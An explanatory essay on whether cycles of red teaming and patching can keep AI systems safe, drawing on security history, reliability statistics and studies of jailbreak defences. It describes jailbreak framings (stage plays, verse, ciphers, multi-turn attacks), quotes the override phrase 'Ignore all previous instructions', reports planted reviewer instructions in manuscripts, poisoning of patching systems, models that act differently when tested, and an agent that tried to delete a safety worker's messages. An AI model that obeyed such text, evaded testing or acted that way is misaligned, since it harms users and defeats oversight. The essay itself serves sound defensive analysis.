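# Can testing and patching keep AI systems safe as they grow more capable?

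## What testing and patching means for an AI system

In the testing-and-patching cycle, the developer of an AI system finds a fault, fixes it, checks the fix, releases the system and starts again. A fault is an input or situation in which the system does something its developer meant to prevent. For example, a chatbot might give instructions for making a nerve agent, or an assistant with access to someone's mailbox might forward the mail to a stranger. A patch is a change that removes a known fault, either by retraining the model or by altering what surrounds it. Most of the systems discussed here have at their core a large language model, which is a network of numerical parameters. Developers first train it on huge amounts of text to predict the next word, then train it again on a much smaller set of examples to follow instructions and refuse certain requests.

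People disagree about how well repeated testing and patching can keep AI systems safe as they become more capable, and about whether fixing known faults protects against unforeseen threats, partly because they judge the process by different standards. In *Security practices in AI development*, Spelda and Stritecky (2025) look for a guarantee. They describe developers who alternate between training a model to behave and attacking it to find the gaps, before and after release, and they conclude that even several rounds give no dependable assurance. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) asks whether safeguards hinder people who mean harm. He finds them "modestly effective" on models that the developer runs on its own servers, in an arms race that is still going on. These conclusions can both be right, but neither settles whether a modest benefit grows,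 holds or shrinks as models improve, which is what most of the argument is about.

### One turn of the cycle

A hypothetical company runs a general chat assistant and does not want it to write phishing emails, which impersonate a bank or an employer to get the reader's password.

The company begins by searching for ways around its own rule. It writes down a threat model, a stated account of who might cause harm, by what means and to what end: here, a small-time fraudster with an ordinary account, no technical training and a need for several hundred convincing letters. Then comes red teaming, in which people, or another AI, deliberately attack the system to find its faults before others do. One tester asks for a phishing email outright and gets a refusal. She then asks for a scene in a stage play in which a con man reads his latest letter aloud, and the assistant writes a letter that would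 fool most people's relatives. She has found a jailbreak, a technique by which a user gets a model to give help that its safeguards should block. (A safeguard is anything meant to stop harmful behaviour: refusal training, filters, monitoring, limits on access.)

Her report gives the exact wording of the request, the version of the model and its answer. Since a model may answer the same request differently each time, she sends it twenty times and gets a usable letter fourteen times. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that get the forbidden result, is 70 per cent. Her colleagues then judge how serious this is by asking how much damage the letter could do, how much skill the trick takes, and how many kinds of forbidden request it works on. If the stage play also produces malware, forged invoices and everything else on the company's list of forbidden cybercrime, it is a universal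 jailbreak, one that works across a whole class of forbidden requests, and they give it top priority.

The company can apply the fix at any of three levels, which Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) distinguish in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*. The model is the trained network, the product is what the company makes with it, and the system also includes the monitoring, staff and users. In the model, the company can use adversarial training, which means training the model on attacks that have succeeded so that it resists them. In the product, it can add a classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks requests or answers it classifies as harmful. In the wider system, it can close the accounts of people who repeatedly attempt attacks.

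Next the company tests again. Suppose the stage-play trick now works once in twenty attempts. The testers also try it as a sonnet and in Portuguese. They send harmless requests too, because the safeguards may now block a playwright who wants help writing a con man. Blocking a harmless request is called a false refusal, and a patch that stops the fraudster by refusing all drama is a poor one. If the balance between successful attacks and false refusals looks tolerable, the company releases the system, perhaps with a safety case, a written argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. After release, staff read reports from outside researchers, look for odd patterns in the traffic, and take what they find back to the testers.

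All of this assumes that the company still controls the model. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Users can leave out the classifier and train away the refusals, and, as Rescorla points out, the developer cannot undo the release.

### Penetrate and patch

Programmers ran this loop for decades before chatbots existed, under the name "penetrate and patch". *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws*, a 1994 Naval Research Laboratory survey by Landwehr, Bull and colleagues, describes it as the paradigm of early computer security, in which analysts looked for flaws and tried to remove them. Most of the serious efforts followed a method from the early 1970s. An analyst learned how the system worked, guessed where flaws might lie, checked the guesses against documents and tests, and then generalised from the confirmed flaws to decide where to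 look next. In most cases the work never ended. Some fixes introduced new flaws, and some flaws had to stay because the system could not run without them. This experience pushed researchers towards designing systems securely from the start, though according to the survey, newly built systems still need testing.

By the end of the 1990s, "penetrate and patch" had become a criticism as well as a description. The subtitle of *Testing for security during development* (McGraw, 1998) called for scrapping the practice. McGraw objected to its timing, because so-called tiger teams attacked a network after release and the owners then patched the particular holes the teams had used. In *The Network Police Blotter*, Marcus Ranum (2000), a designer of security products, named penetrate and patch as the current trend and mocked it as "kludging your way into heaven", a kludge being a clumsy improvised repair.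 In the same column he welcomed software that would install its own patches, since users so often failed to, but he worried that vendors who could ship a fix at any time would stop bothering to get a release right.

Even critics of penetrate and patch saw a use for testing. In his 2004 essay *Software Security*, McGraw described it as one of the standard approaches but objected that it dealt with problems after attackers had exploited them. He still recommended penetration tests guided by an analysis of the system's design, close monitoring of systems in use, and a way to pass lessons from real attacks to developers. He argued that a system that fails an easy penetration test is in deep trouble, but that passing one shows very little.

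Schneier (2008), in *Lesson From the DNS Bug*, argued against what he called the patch treadmill with a case that bears closely on unforeseen threats. Dan Kaminsky, a security researcher, had found a way to corrupt the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns a site's name into a numerical address, so that a user who typed a bank's name would land on a criminal's page. He worked quietly with vendors for months, and on 8 July they announced a patch. He asked for a month's silence while everyone installed it, but the details of the flaw leaked in about two weeks. One program, written in 2000 by the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein, needed no patch because he had included a precaution against the general class of attack, without knowing of Kaminsky's particular one.

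### What changes when the software is a model

A software bug can usually be traced to specific lines of code. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a program reserves a hundred slots in memory, and a later line writes to the slot after the last one, overwriting a neighbouring variable. A programmer can find that line, correct it and explain why the program now works. The con man's letter can't be traced to a line like that, because it comes from parameters that also produce the assistant's good dialogue and honest business letters, and retraining changes those parameters together. Rescorla adds that nobody can reliably predict how a model will behave on new inputs, even ones very similar to its training data.

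A chatbot also has to handle a far wider range of input than ordinary software. A web form that asks for a date can reject anything else, but a chatbot has to accept whatever people write. Safety training that held in plain English has failed when users put the same request in another language or in base64, a scheme for writing data as letters and digits. Williams-King and colleagues expect such failures to continue because a model can act on many more inputs than its safety training can cover. The difference from ordinary software is one of degree. Spelda and Stritecky, drawing on the philosophy of computing, note that even a simple program has more possible paths through it than anyone could test, so a verdict on ordinary software is also a prediction from a sample. But a programmer can narrow what a program accepts, whereas narrowing a chatbot's input that far would leave its developer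 without a product to sell.

A newly trained model can differ from its predecessor in every parameter, whereas an update to a word processor leaves most of the old code in place. The developer of a new model can reuse its list of old attacks, and perhaps its classifiers, but has to run the tests again. It also has to find out what the new model can do, because models can have abilities that developers did not specifically tune them for. Rescorla lists many such abilities, including finding vulnerabilities in software and proving theorems.

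### Three kinds of fault

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. The methods can be almost silly. Rescorla's examples include writing the forbidden request as verse, and asking a series of questions about a character in a novel who ends up writing a fraudulent email about concert tickets. Because attackers have to use the developer's own service, the developer can at least monitor them, slow them down or ban them.

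Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material an AI reads, such as a web page, to turn the AI against its user. Rescorla reports that in 2025 a researcher found hidden instructions in 18 scientific manuscripts telling any AI reviewer to give a positive review, though it is unclear how well they worked. Such attacks are possible because current language models enforce no security boundary between an application's instructions and the untrusted text that arrives with them, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The same gap let users override developers' standing instructions. According to Williams-King and colleagues, the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions" did this on OpenAI's leading models from September 2022 to July 2024. The British centre advises limiting the damage, since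 defenders may never fully eliminate this type of flaw, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*.

AI systems can misbehave without an attacker prompting them. Microsoft's Sydney chatbot told a reporter that it loved him. An AI agent, a system that can take actions as well as write, tried to delete all the messages of a Meta employee who worked on safety and alignment. Rescorla treats the two as the same problem, because an agent acts by producing text that other software carries out, so faulty text can reach a tool as easily as a reader. A repair can also cause misbehaviour. He cites the attempt to make the Grok chatbot less "woke", after which it called itself "MechaHitler". With no attacker, the developer has no account to ban, but it can retrain the model or restrict what the model can access.

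### Four degrees of novelty

Whether a patch helps against the unforeseen depends on how unforeseen the threat is. The invented company, having patched the stage play, could meet any of the following:

1. A variant of a known attack. The fraudster asks for a radio drama.
2. A new kind of attack aimed at a known harm. He spreads the request over ten messages, each innocent by itself. Phishing was on the company's list; this route to it was not.
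3. A new harm made possible by a new capability. The next version of the assistant can browse the web and send mail, so it can choose the victims, write to each and answer their replies. No one had tested for that, because no earlier version could do it.
4. Harm that starts with the model itself. Nobody asks for anything forbidden, and the assistant, in the course of some ordinary task, does damage of its own accord.

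Defending against a new kind of attack is already much harder than defending against a variant of a known one. Wang and colleagues report that models trained to withstand jailbreaks in a single message remain highly vulnerable to jailbreaks spread over a conversation. Bernstein's program shows that a designer can sometimes protect against an attack he has never seen, but he did not have to imagine a new harm, since sending people to a false address was an old one.

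Harm that starts with the model poses its own difficulty because tests may not reveal it. Williams-King and colleagues compare this problem to malicious software that checks whether it is running on the kind of simulated computer analysts use and, if so, does nothing harmful. Some ransomware does nothing on a machine with a Russian keyboard. A model with evaluation awareness, meaning it recognises when it is being tested, could likewise act one way during testing and another after release.

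### The case for the cycle and the case against it

The argument for testing and patching starts from the premise that builders do not know what a safe system looks like until somebody breaks an unsafe one in front of them. Errata Security's *Why the "Pentrate and Patch" idea is not only great, but also* (2008), a reply to Ranum from a firm that carried out such tests, gives the example of programmers who did not believe that attackers could exploit certain memory errors until a tester showed them. On this account, a good tester uses each flaw to find broader fixes. A guessable password leads to a better password policy, and one memory error leads to protections that make many others harder to exploit. The endless supply of bugs does not prove that the method fails, since programmers keep writing new code. Applied to AI, the argument is that the developer of a hosted model learns from real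 use, and each round of patching removes an attack that used to be easy. Wang and colleagues think that the harder single-message attacks are mostly separate defects that developers can patch quickly, and that a realistic attacker cannot count on unlimited attempts before losing his account. Even Spelda and Stritecky grant that there is some evidence that classifiers make jailbreaking harder.

Williams-King and colleagues, including the machine-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, reply that patching takes more effort than attacking, so a defender does not get ahead by repeating it. A patch blocks one specific attack but leaves the system open to similar ones. These are easy enough to find that bloggers keep lists of working jailbreaks, while each defence takes real effort and carries over poorly to other attacks. They point to memory errors in C and C++, which still make up about 70 per cent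 of reported vulnerabilities after decades of research and repair. Eliminating these errors takes a language that does not permit them or a mathematical proof that the code is free of them. They see safety training as a similar late addition to a system built for other purposes, and they want guarantees before release where one failure could be catastrophic. Such guarantees are expensive even for ordinary code. They give the example of NASA, which spends about $30 million a year on a 400,000-line program to hold it to 0.01 bugs per thousand lines, or about four in all, and has still lost missions to software faults.

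## What a clean test result shows

Suppose the company patches the stage-play trick again, and its testers then make 1,500 attempts, in every wording they can think of, without getting a phishing letter. The trick may no longer work, or it may work so rarely that all 1,500 attempts missed it by chance. The testers can use statistics to put an upper limit on how often it could still work.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Values of p are usually treated as implausible if they would give a clean run less than a 5 per cent chance. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate after n clean tests. For 1,500 attempts, it is 0.2 per cent.

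Even a low success rate matters because an attacker can keep trying. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 0.2 per cent and k at 1,000, that chance is about 86 per cent. The result is the same whether one fraudster tries a thousand times or a thousand fraudsters try once each.

The upper bound is pessimistic, since the true rate may be much lower. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) works out what to expect if one starts with no opinion about the failure rate. After a failure-free period of any length, there is an even chance that the next failure will come within another period of the same length. In the company's case, 1,500 clean attempts give an even chance that the next 1,500 will also be clean, and a 40 per cent chance that at least one of the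 next 1,000 will produce a letter. Someone who already had good reasons to trust the system can be more optimistic, but then little of their confidence comes from the test.

Both calculations assume that the attempts are independent and that attackers will draw theirs from the same pool as the testers. Neither assumption holds for real attackers, who read a refusal and change their next request. Once somebody finds a wording that works, he can post it, and the success rate for everyone who copies it jumps from 0.2 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. The testers' attempts may overlap as well. If most of the 1,500 wordings are small changes to the same few ideas, the company has learned much less than it would from 1,500 independent attempts. Dependence can also help the defender, because a fraudster who loses his account after thirty suspicious requests never makes the other 970.

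How testers choose their attempts can matter more than how many they make. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of attacking GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with the same number of queries for each. Human experts found 12 faults, fixed templates 18, an earlier automated method 23, and the team's own automated search 47. These figures come from the search's developers and cover only one model. Still, their search kept finding new faults after the other methods had levelled off, so a tester who stops finding faults may have exhausted only one way of looking for them.

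### Testing, repairing and testing again

The 3/n rule applies to a system that stays the same, but patching changes the system. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, found a limit on the failure rate that takes repair into account. They wrote about ordinary software and measured its use in hours, but the argument works equally well if use is measured in number of tests.

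Suppose a system starts with N faults, each with its own small chance λ of being set off by any one test, and the developer removes every fault the first time it appears. The chance that a fault survives t tests is then about e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. Only surviving faults can cause harm, so a fault's average contribution to the failure rate after t tests is λ × e^(−λt). This is small for faults with a large λ, because testers have almost certainly found them already, and also for faults with a tiny λ, because they are rarely set off.

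The fault that contributes most lies in between. The derivative of λ × e^(−λt) with respect to λ is (1 − λt) × e^(−λt), which is zero when λ = 1/t, and the contribution there is 1/(e × t). No fault can contribute more than this on average, so N faults together contribute at most N/(e × t).

If a system starts with 1,000 faults, a million tests bring its failure rate down to at most about 3.7 in 10,000. Each tenfold reduction in that bound takes ten times as much testing, so lowering it to one in a million takes about 370 million tests.

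The result gives the cycle some mathematical support. If its assumptions hold, repeated repair will help even if the developer does not know in advance where the faults are. The bound usually overstates the failure rate, because the system reaches it only if all the faults are equally easy to trigger. If their rates are spread evenly over five orders of magnitude, the true failure rate can be about four times lower than the bound. Bishop and Bloomfield checked the theory against several sets of records. In an experiment with three programs containing 31 known faults, most of the running times between failures were at least as long as the minimum the theory predicted, and a faulty repair caused the one that fell far short.

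Other records show the same slow progress. Littlewood and Strigini followed the testing of a command and control system from its 40th failure to its 130th. Total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers had already removed the faults that showed up often, so each later repair improved reliability less. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

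The assumptions behind the bound fit AI systems poorly. One is that every repair is perfect, but the company's first patch only made the stage-play trick work less often. Bishop and Bloomfield consider a milder problem, in which a fault has to appear several times before the programmers diagnose it correctly. If it takes ten appearances, the bound is ten times higher, so after a million tests the thousand-fault system could still fail up to about 3.7 times in 1,000.

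Repairs can also add faults. Bishop and Bloomfield think this matters little in the long run, because further testing will reduce the risk from the new fault just as it did for the old one. Littlewood and Strigini are more worried. They point out that there is no limit to the damage a bad fix might do, and that the only apparent way to rule out such damage is to run the repaired system for a long time without trouble. This is a serious problem when a developer patches a model by retraining it, because the 1,500 clean attempts were evidence only about the version that the testers attacked. An entirely new model may also have a different N.

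Use after release also won't resemble the tests for long. Bishop and Bloomfield show that when people start using a program in a new way, failures can rise above the bound until testing has covered the new use. Their records from telephone exchanges show dips in reliability that seem to date from installations at new sites. Giving an assistant the ability to browse the web and send mail is a bigger change than installing an exchange at a new site. Attackers make the problem worse because they deliberately look for whatever the testers left out, and a model that can tell when it is being tested might behave well only in the tests.

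Finally, using the bound requires a value for N, the number of faults. Programmers can estimate N for ordinary software from its length, but there is no obvious way to estimate it from a model's parameters. Bishop and Bloomfield mention an extreme case in which a program has infinitely many infinitely small faults, so testing and repairing it would leave its failure rate unchanged.

### How much testing is enough

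Whether this matters depends on how rare failures must be. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) takes its standard from aircraft control, where the permitted chance of failure may be one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this standard would run for about ten billion hours between failures on average. Seeing one failure would take about 1.1 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

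Fixing bugs as testing finds them does not make the target achievable. Butler and Finelli took six programs from an earlier experiment in which researchers had removed bugs one at a time. In one program, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. Extending the trend, they calculated that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft standard, and that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. The corresponding times for the other five programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

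Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for a system that receives inputs slowly in use but that engineers can test quickly. If the system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to about sixteen months. A chatbot partly shares this advantage, because its developer can run thousands of copies at once. But Butler and Finelli also warned that somebody has to decide whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than producing it. By the 3/n rule, showing that a chatbot fails less than once in a billion requests would take three billion clean tests, with every answer judged correctly. At that failure rate, a service that handles billions of requests a day would still fail every day or so.

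Testing two safeguards separately doesn't establish how often an attack gets past both, because they may fail on the same attacks. If refusal training and a classifier each miss one attack in a thousand, together they would miss one in a million, provided that they fail independently. Aircraft engineers had the similar idea of having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 such versions and a million inputs, in which different versions failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everybody. Likewise, a request in an unusual language might get past both the refusal training and the classifier. To establish a joint miss rate of one in a million by testing, the developer has to attack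 the two safeguards together and needs about three million attempts without a miss.

These authors all saw some value in testing. Littlewood and Strigini say that it can support modest claims, and they mention guidelines for British nuclear power stations that forbid assuming safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 realistic tests without a failure would support that claim, and the stations rely on separate protection for the rest of the safety they need. For phishing letters, a modest claim may be all the company needs. Where one success would be a disaster, supporting a strong enough claim takes a forbidding number of tests.

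### One attacker against a much larger tester

The calculations so far treat failures as accidents. Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, used similar arithmetic for a contest between two people looking for the same bugs. He supposed that a large product such as Windows 2000 has a million bugs, each causing a failure once in a billion hours of testing. Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army, wants to break into a British Army computer and can do 1,000 hours of testing a year. Brian, who defends it, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and the equivalent of 10 million hours of testing a year.

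With a million bugs, testers find one for every 1,000 hours of work. In the first year Paddy finds one bug and Brian finds about 10,000, or 1 per cent of the total, so there is a 1 per cent chance that Brian has found Paddy's bug. (Anderson prints 100,000 bugs and 10 per cent, but his own assumptions give figures a tenth as large, which makes his point stronger.) After ten years Brian has found nearly a tenth of all the bugs and Paddy has found ten. The chance that Brian has found all ten of Paddy's is almost zero, even though he has done 10,000 times as much work.

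Anderson saw some limits to the advantage that Paddy, the attacker, has over Brian, the defender. If only one bug in a hundred affects security, Paddy needs a hundred helpers, though he still needs far fewer resources than Brian. A single repair, such as a new compiler that prevents a common kind of memory error, might remove a large class of bugs. Designers could also make the security-critical part of the product small enough for testers to find every bug in it, but he thought commercial pressure worked against this.

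Paddy works in private on his own copy of the product, much as an attacker can with an open-weight model. If he had to use a hosted chatbot, Brian could watch him try, and might learn of the bug as soon as Paddy found it. In the example, both men also search at random in the same way. If Brian could search more cleverly than Paddy, as automated red teaming might allow, he would close some of the gap, unless Paddy could use the same tools.

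### Learning from attacks that failed

The 3/n rule treats all refused requests alike. But a model that refuses a request once may comply if someone sends it ten thousand times, and some refused requests are much closer to working than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used these differences to estimate risks too rare to appear in a small test. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

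The researchers began with each request's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to it will contain the forbidden behaviour. The highest probability in a collection of requests usually rises as the collection grows, and they found that this rise follows a regular pattern. They converted each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score increases. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores in a small sample and extended it to predict the highest probability in a much larger one.

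The test of the method used 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, written by a version of Claude without the usual refusals. The method used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast how likely the most effective of 10,000 to 90,000 other requests was to elicit a harmful answer. The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when forecasting from 900 requests to 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical method. The experiments also showed that many requests can add up to a large risk even when each has only a small chance of working.

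A factor of ten is a large margin of error, and a forecast that is too low in a third of cases will sometimes wrongly reassure a developer. In most of the experiments, the researchers measured how likely the model was to produce one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which takes less work than judging whole answers. In a smaller test, they checked full answers for a keyword anywhere in the text. The method's predictions of whether some request would succeed more than half the time were correct in 75 per cent of cases in that test.

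The larger limitation is that the big collection came from the same source as the small sample. Jones and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to refusals or users who find new uses for a model. Their forecasts also covered at most a thousandfold increase in scale, and a real service may need a millionfold increase. They expect the method to extend further, and suggest running it on live traffic so that the forecasts keep up with changes in use. The invented company could use it to estimate how often variants of the stage play will work among a hundred thousand more requests of that sort, but not to forecast an attack spread over ten innocent messages if every test had used only one.

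### A different test, a different ranking

That omission can reverse the models' ranking. In 2026 Cisco, which sells AI security products, attacked 15 proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, first with single messages and then with conversations in which the attacker could respond to a refusal. It used about 30,000 single messages and nearly 7,000 attacks spread over more than 1,400 conversations, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*. The attack success rates below come from Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco blog post and a news report by SiliconANGLE (2026).

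| Model | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% |

Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast looked equally weak in the single-message test, but in conversation Nova 2 Lite was the most resistant of the 15 models and Grok the least. Eight of the models had a gap of more than 15 percentage points between the two tests, and all three of Amazon's models did better in conversation. A developer therefore can't estimate how a model will do in conversation by adjusting its single-message score by a fixed amount.

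The exact percentages warrant some caution. Cisco has a commercial interest in showing that models need protection, and products usually add further safeguards around a model. Hate speech, profanity and specialised advice got through most often in the single-message test, so a high rate does not mean that a model readily helps with weapons. If Cisco divided its conversations evenly, each model had fewer than a hundred, and several attacks within one conversation are hardly independent trials. That is enough data to distinguish 8 per cent from 88 per cent, but not to reliably rank models with similar rates.

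A model's settings can greatly change its test results. When Cisco switched on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering, the success rate of attacks in conversation fell by more than 40 percentage points. The researchers found no public benchmark or developer documentation that showed this kind of variation, according to Help Net Security.

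## How a fix is made and how far it carries

Once the testers have a list of requests that produced a phishing letter, the company can retrain the assistant, train or adjust a classifier, rewrite the rules and instructions around the model, or take away some of the assistant's tools. The choice affects how soon the fix reaches users and what else it might break.

### Retraining the model

Retraining starts from the requests that drew bad answers. The company pairs each bad answer with a better one. Here, the bad answer is the con man's letter, and the better one writes the scene without a letter anyone could send. Developers often use such pairs to train a reward model, a second network that scores answers, and then adjust the assistant's parameters so that its answers score higher. But the reward model can have faults too. If it gives the con man's letter a high score, further training will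 make the letter more likely. In *ARES*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) therefore repaired the reward model before retraining the assistant.

They also mixed in ordinary helpful conversations and harmless requests that sound dangerous, and measured the effect of leaving out each. Without the ordinary conversations, the model's score on a test of general knowledge fell from 56 to 51 per cent. Without the dangerous-sounding requests, false refusals rose from 10 to 19 per cent on a test designed to provoke them, while the share of safe answers to a set of harmful requests rose only from 97 to 99 per cent.

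After nine hours of searching for faults, the repair took four hours on eight graphics processors, but the model had only 1.7 billion parameters. Retraining a leading commercial model takes far longer. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) says retraining is so slow and expensive that a deployed model's safety training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks. Retraining may also merely teach the model to hide a fault in situations that resemble the tests.

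### Changing what surrounds the model

Training a classifier takes similar material, with examples of attacks and harmless requests, each correctly labeled. This training doesn't change the main model, so the assistant writes as well as before if the classifier lets the request through. The developer can therefore update the classifier much more often than the main model. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a weekly routine for an earlier version of its classifier, in which outsiders attack a guarded AI agent for four days and the developers spend the next three retraining the classifier on the attacks that worked.

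A classifier gives each request a score, and the company blocks everything above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold is an even quicker fix because it needs no training, but it blocks more requests from playwrights as well as from fraudsters. Retraining is slower but can do better, because it can teach the classifier to tell the two apart.

The company can also change the instructions that the assistant receives before each conversation, for example by telling it never to write a usable fraudulent letter, even in fiction. This takes effect immediately, but the model may not follow the instruction. A rule in ordinary software is more dependable, but it blocks only what it describes. For example, a filter for the words "con man" would miss a request that used "swindler" instead, and would block a harmless review of a film about a con man.

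Slater (2025), in *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models*, automated the writing of such rules. One language model checked every answer before the user saw it and blocked any it found harmful. Another then wrote a rule to catch similar requests earlier, based on either patterns of characters or similarity in meaning. In each trial, the system wrote about 240 rules in response to 520 attacks. The rules stopped 68.5 per cent of attacks that were new to the system. The checking model handled the rest, so harmful answers reached users no more often than they had with the familiar attacks. Since that model could already detect the harm, the rules mainly reduced its work.

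Limiting the assistant's tools reduces what a faulty answer can lead to, without correcting the answer itself. Suppose the next version of the assistant can send email. The company could make the user approve each message, or allow only twenty recipients a day. Programmers can write and test either limit like any other software, and it applies however the request for the letter was worded. But the fraudster can still copy the letter into his own email program, and the daily cap would prevent a club secretary from using the assistant to email all 200 members in one day.

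### Learning from a single example

A patch that blocks an attack framed as a stage play is worth much more if it also blocks the same attack framed as a radio drama. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of how far fixes carry over to such variants in *Rapid Response*. They assumed that some attacks would always get through, and tried to block a whole class of attacks after seeing only a few examples.

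The researchers took six known jailbreak techniques, such as writing the request in a cipher or leading up to it gradually over a conversation. For each technique, they built one test set with the original form and another with an altered version, such as a different cipher. Each set covered 100 harmful requests, and no request appeared in more than one set. They ran the tests on GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, each behind a classifier that checked incoming requests.

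The method depends on turning one observed attack into many. Peng and colleagues gave a language model a successful jailbreak and had it summarise the strategy, then write new attacks in the same style for other harmful requests. They made 1,000 attempts for each jailbreak technique. They compared five ways of using the results: retraining the classifier, writing pattern rules, training a simpler classifier on numerical summaries of the requests, showing the existing classifier the most similar past attacks, and adding protective text to each user's message.

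Retraining the classifier worked best. Given one example of each technique, it cut the attack success rate by 99.6 per cent on the original techniques and by 93.6 per cent on the altered ones. Pattern rules also did well on the original techniques, reducing the success rate more than fifteenfold, but they lost much more of their effect on the altered ones than the classifier did. Averaged over both kinds of test, the retrained classifier let through about 12 per cent of attacks without the generated variants and about 1.3 per cent with the full set. Using a more capable model to write the variants also helped, though less.

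All five methods caused more false refusals on a collection of real requests to ChatGPT. Peng and colleagues considered the increases acceptable, and the retrained classifier had the smallest. They had set its threshold to keep refusals at their original level, so the improvement did not come simply from blocking more requests of every kind. But they warned that the retrained classifier had trained on requests from the same source as the collection, while the original classifier had probably never trained on that collection. This difference may explain part of the retrained classifier's low refusal rate.

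A reduction of 93.6 per cent means that an attacker who alters his technique needs about fifteen times as many attempts. But the researchers chose the alterations in advance, and they acknowledged that people who knew how the defence worked might design attacks around it. The defence also depends on somebody noticing the first successful attacks. The researchers thought a quick response might not be enough where a single answer could do great harm.

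Piet and colleagues tested how well a jailbreak detector works as attacks change, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2 per cent of attacks at the start and 5.5 per cent nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own classifications, with no new human labels, reduced the miss rate over the whole period from 4 per cent to 0.3 per cent. With or without weekly retraining, the detector wrongly flagged one harmless request in a thousand.

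Weekly retraining worked because most new jailbreaks resembled earlier ones. It failed on completely new attacks, since a detector that labels an attack as harmless will train on its own mistake. Piet and colleagues built a separate monitor for such cases. It extracts the suspected jailbreak from a user's message, attaches it to questions known to be harmful, and checks whether the model answers them. The monitor missed 4.1 per cent of attacks and flagged 1 per cent of harmless requests, a worse record than the weekly detector's, but it found some machine-generated attacks that the detector had missed. They suggest using it to alert human analysts. They assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or adapt to it, so jailbreaks may change faster than they observed once attackers do.

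Anthropic now uses the method from *Rapid Response* in its safeguards, according to *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026). *Rapid Poison* also shows that attackers can corrupt the patching system through the attacks it learns from, so that a patched classifier blocks harmless requests or misses harmful ones. A developer who automates patching therefore has to protect the patching system as well.

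### Searching again after a repair

Few studies repair a model and then look for more faults. Liang and colleagues did so with ARES, which builds plausible requests by combining a topic, an invented identity for the user, a goal and a style of argument, and concentrates on the combinations that work. It found faults at a rate of 63.5 per cent in the first round and 4.3 per cent after one repair.

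ARES searched for faults both before and after the fix, so the second figure partly measures how well the model had learned the kinds of request that ARES makes. A different search might have found more faults. ARES covers only single written messages, and Liang and colleagues say that it may miss faults in long exchanges or ones involving images. They also say that they did not design it to stop the strings of odd characters that some automated attacks add to a request. Even among the kinds of request that ARES makes, 4.3 per cent of attempts succeeded, or about one in 23. If attempts are independent, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding within 16 attempts.

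The repair did carry over to harmful requests that other researchers had collected. The share of safe answers rose from 75 to 95 per cent on HarmBench and from 79 to 97 per cent on StrongReject. ARES used 4,000 examples aimed at this model's own faults. Training on a general safety collection of 10,800 examples raised the shares less, to 88 and 94 per cent. False refusals on the test designed to provoke them rose from 7 to 10 per cent. Developers may see a similar benefit across successive models. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that an automated red-teaming model's attacks worked up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models as on later ones, though the later models may differ in other ways too.

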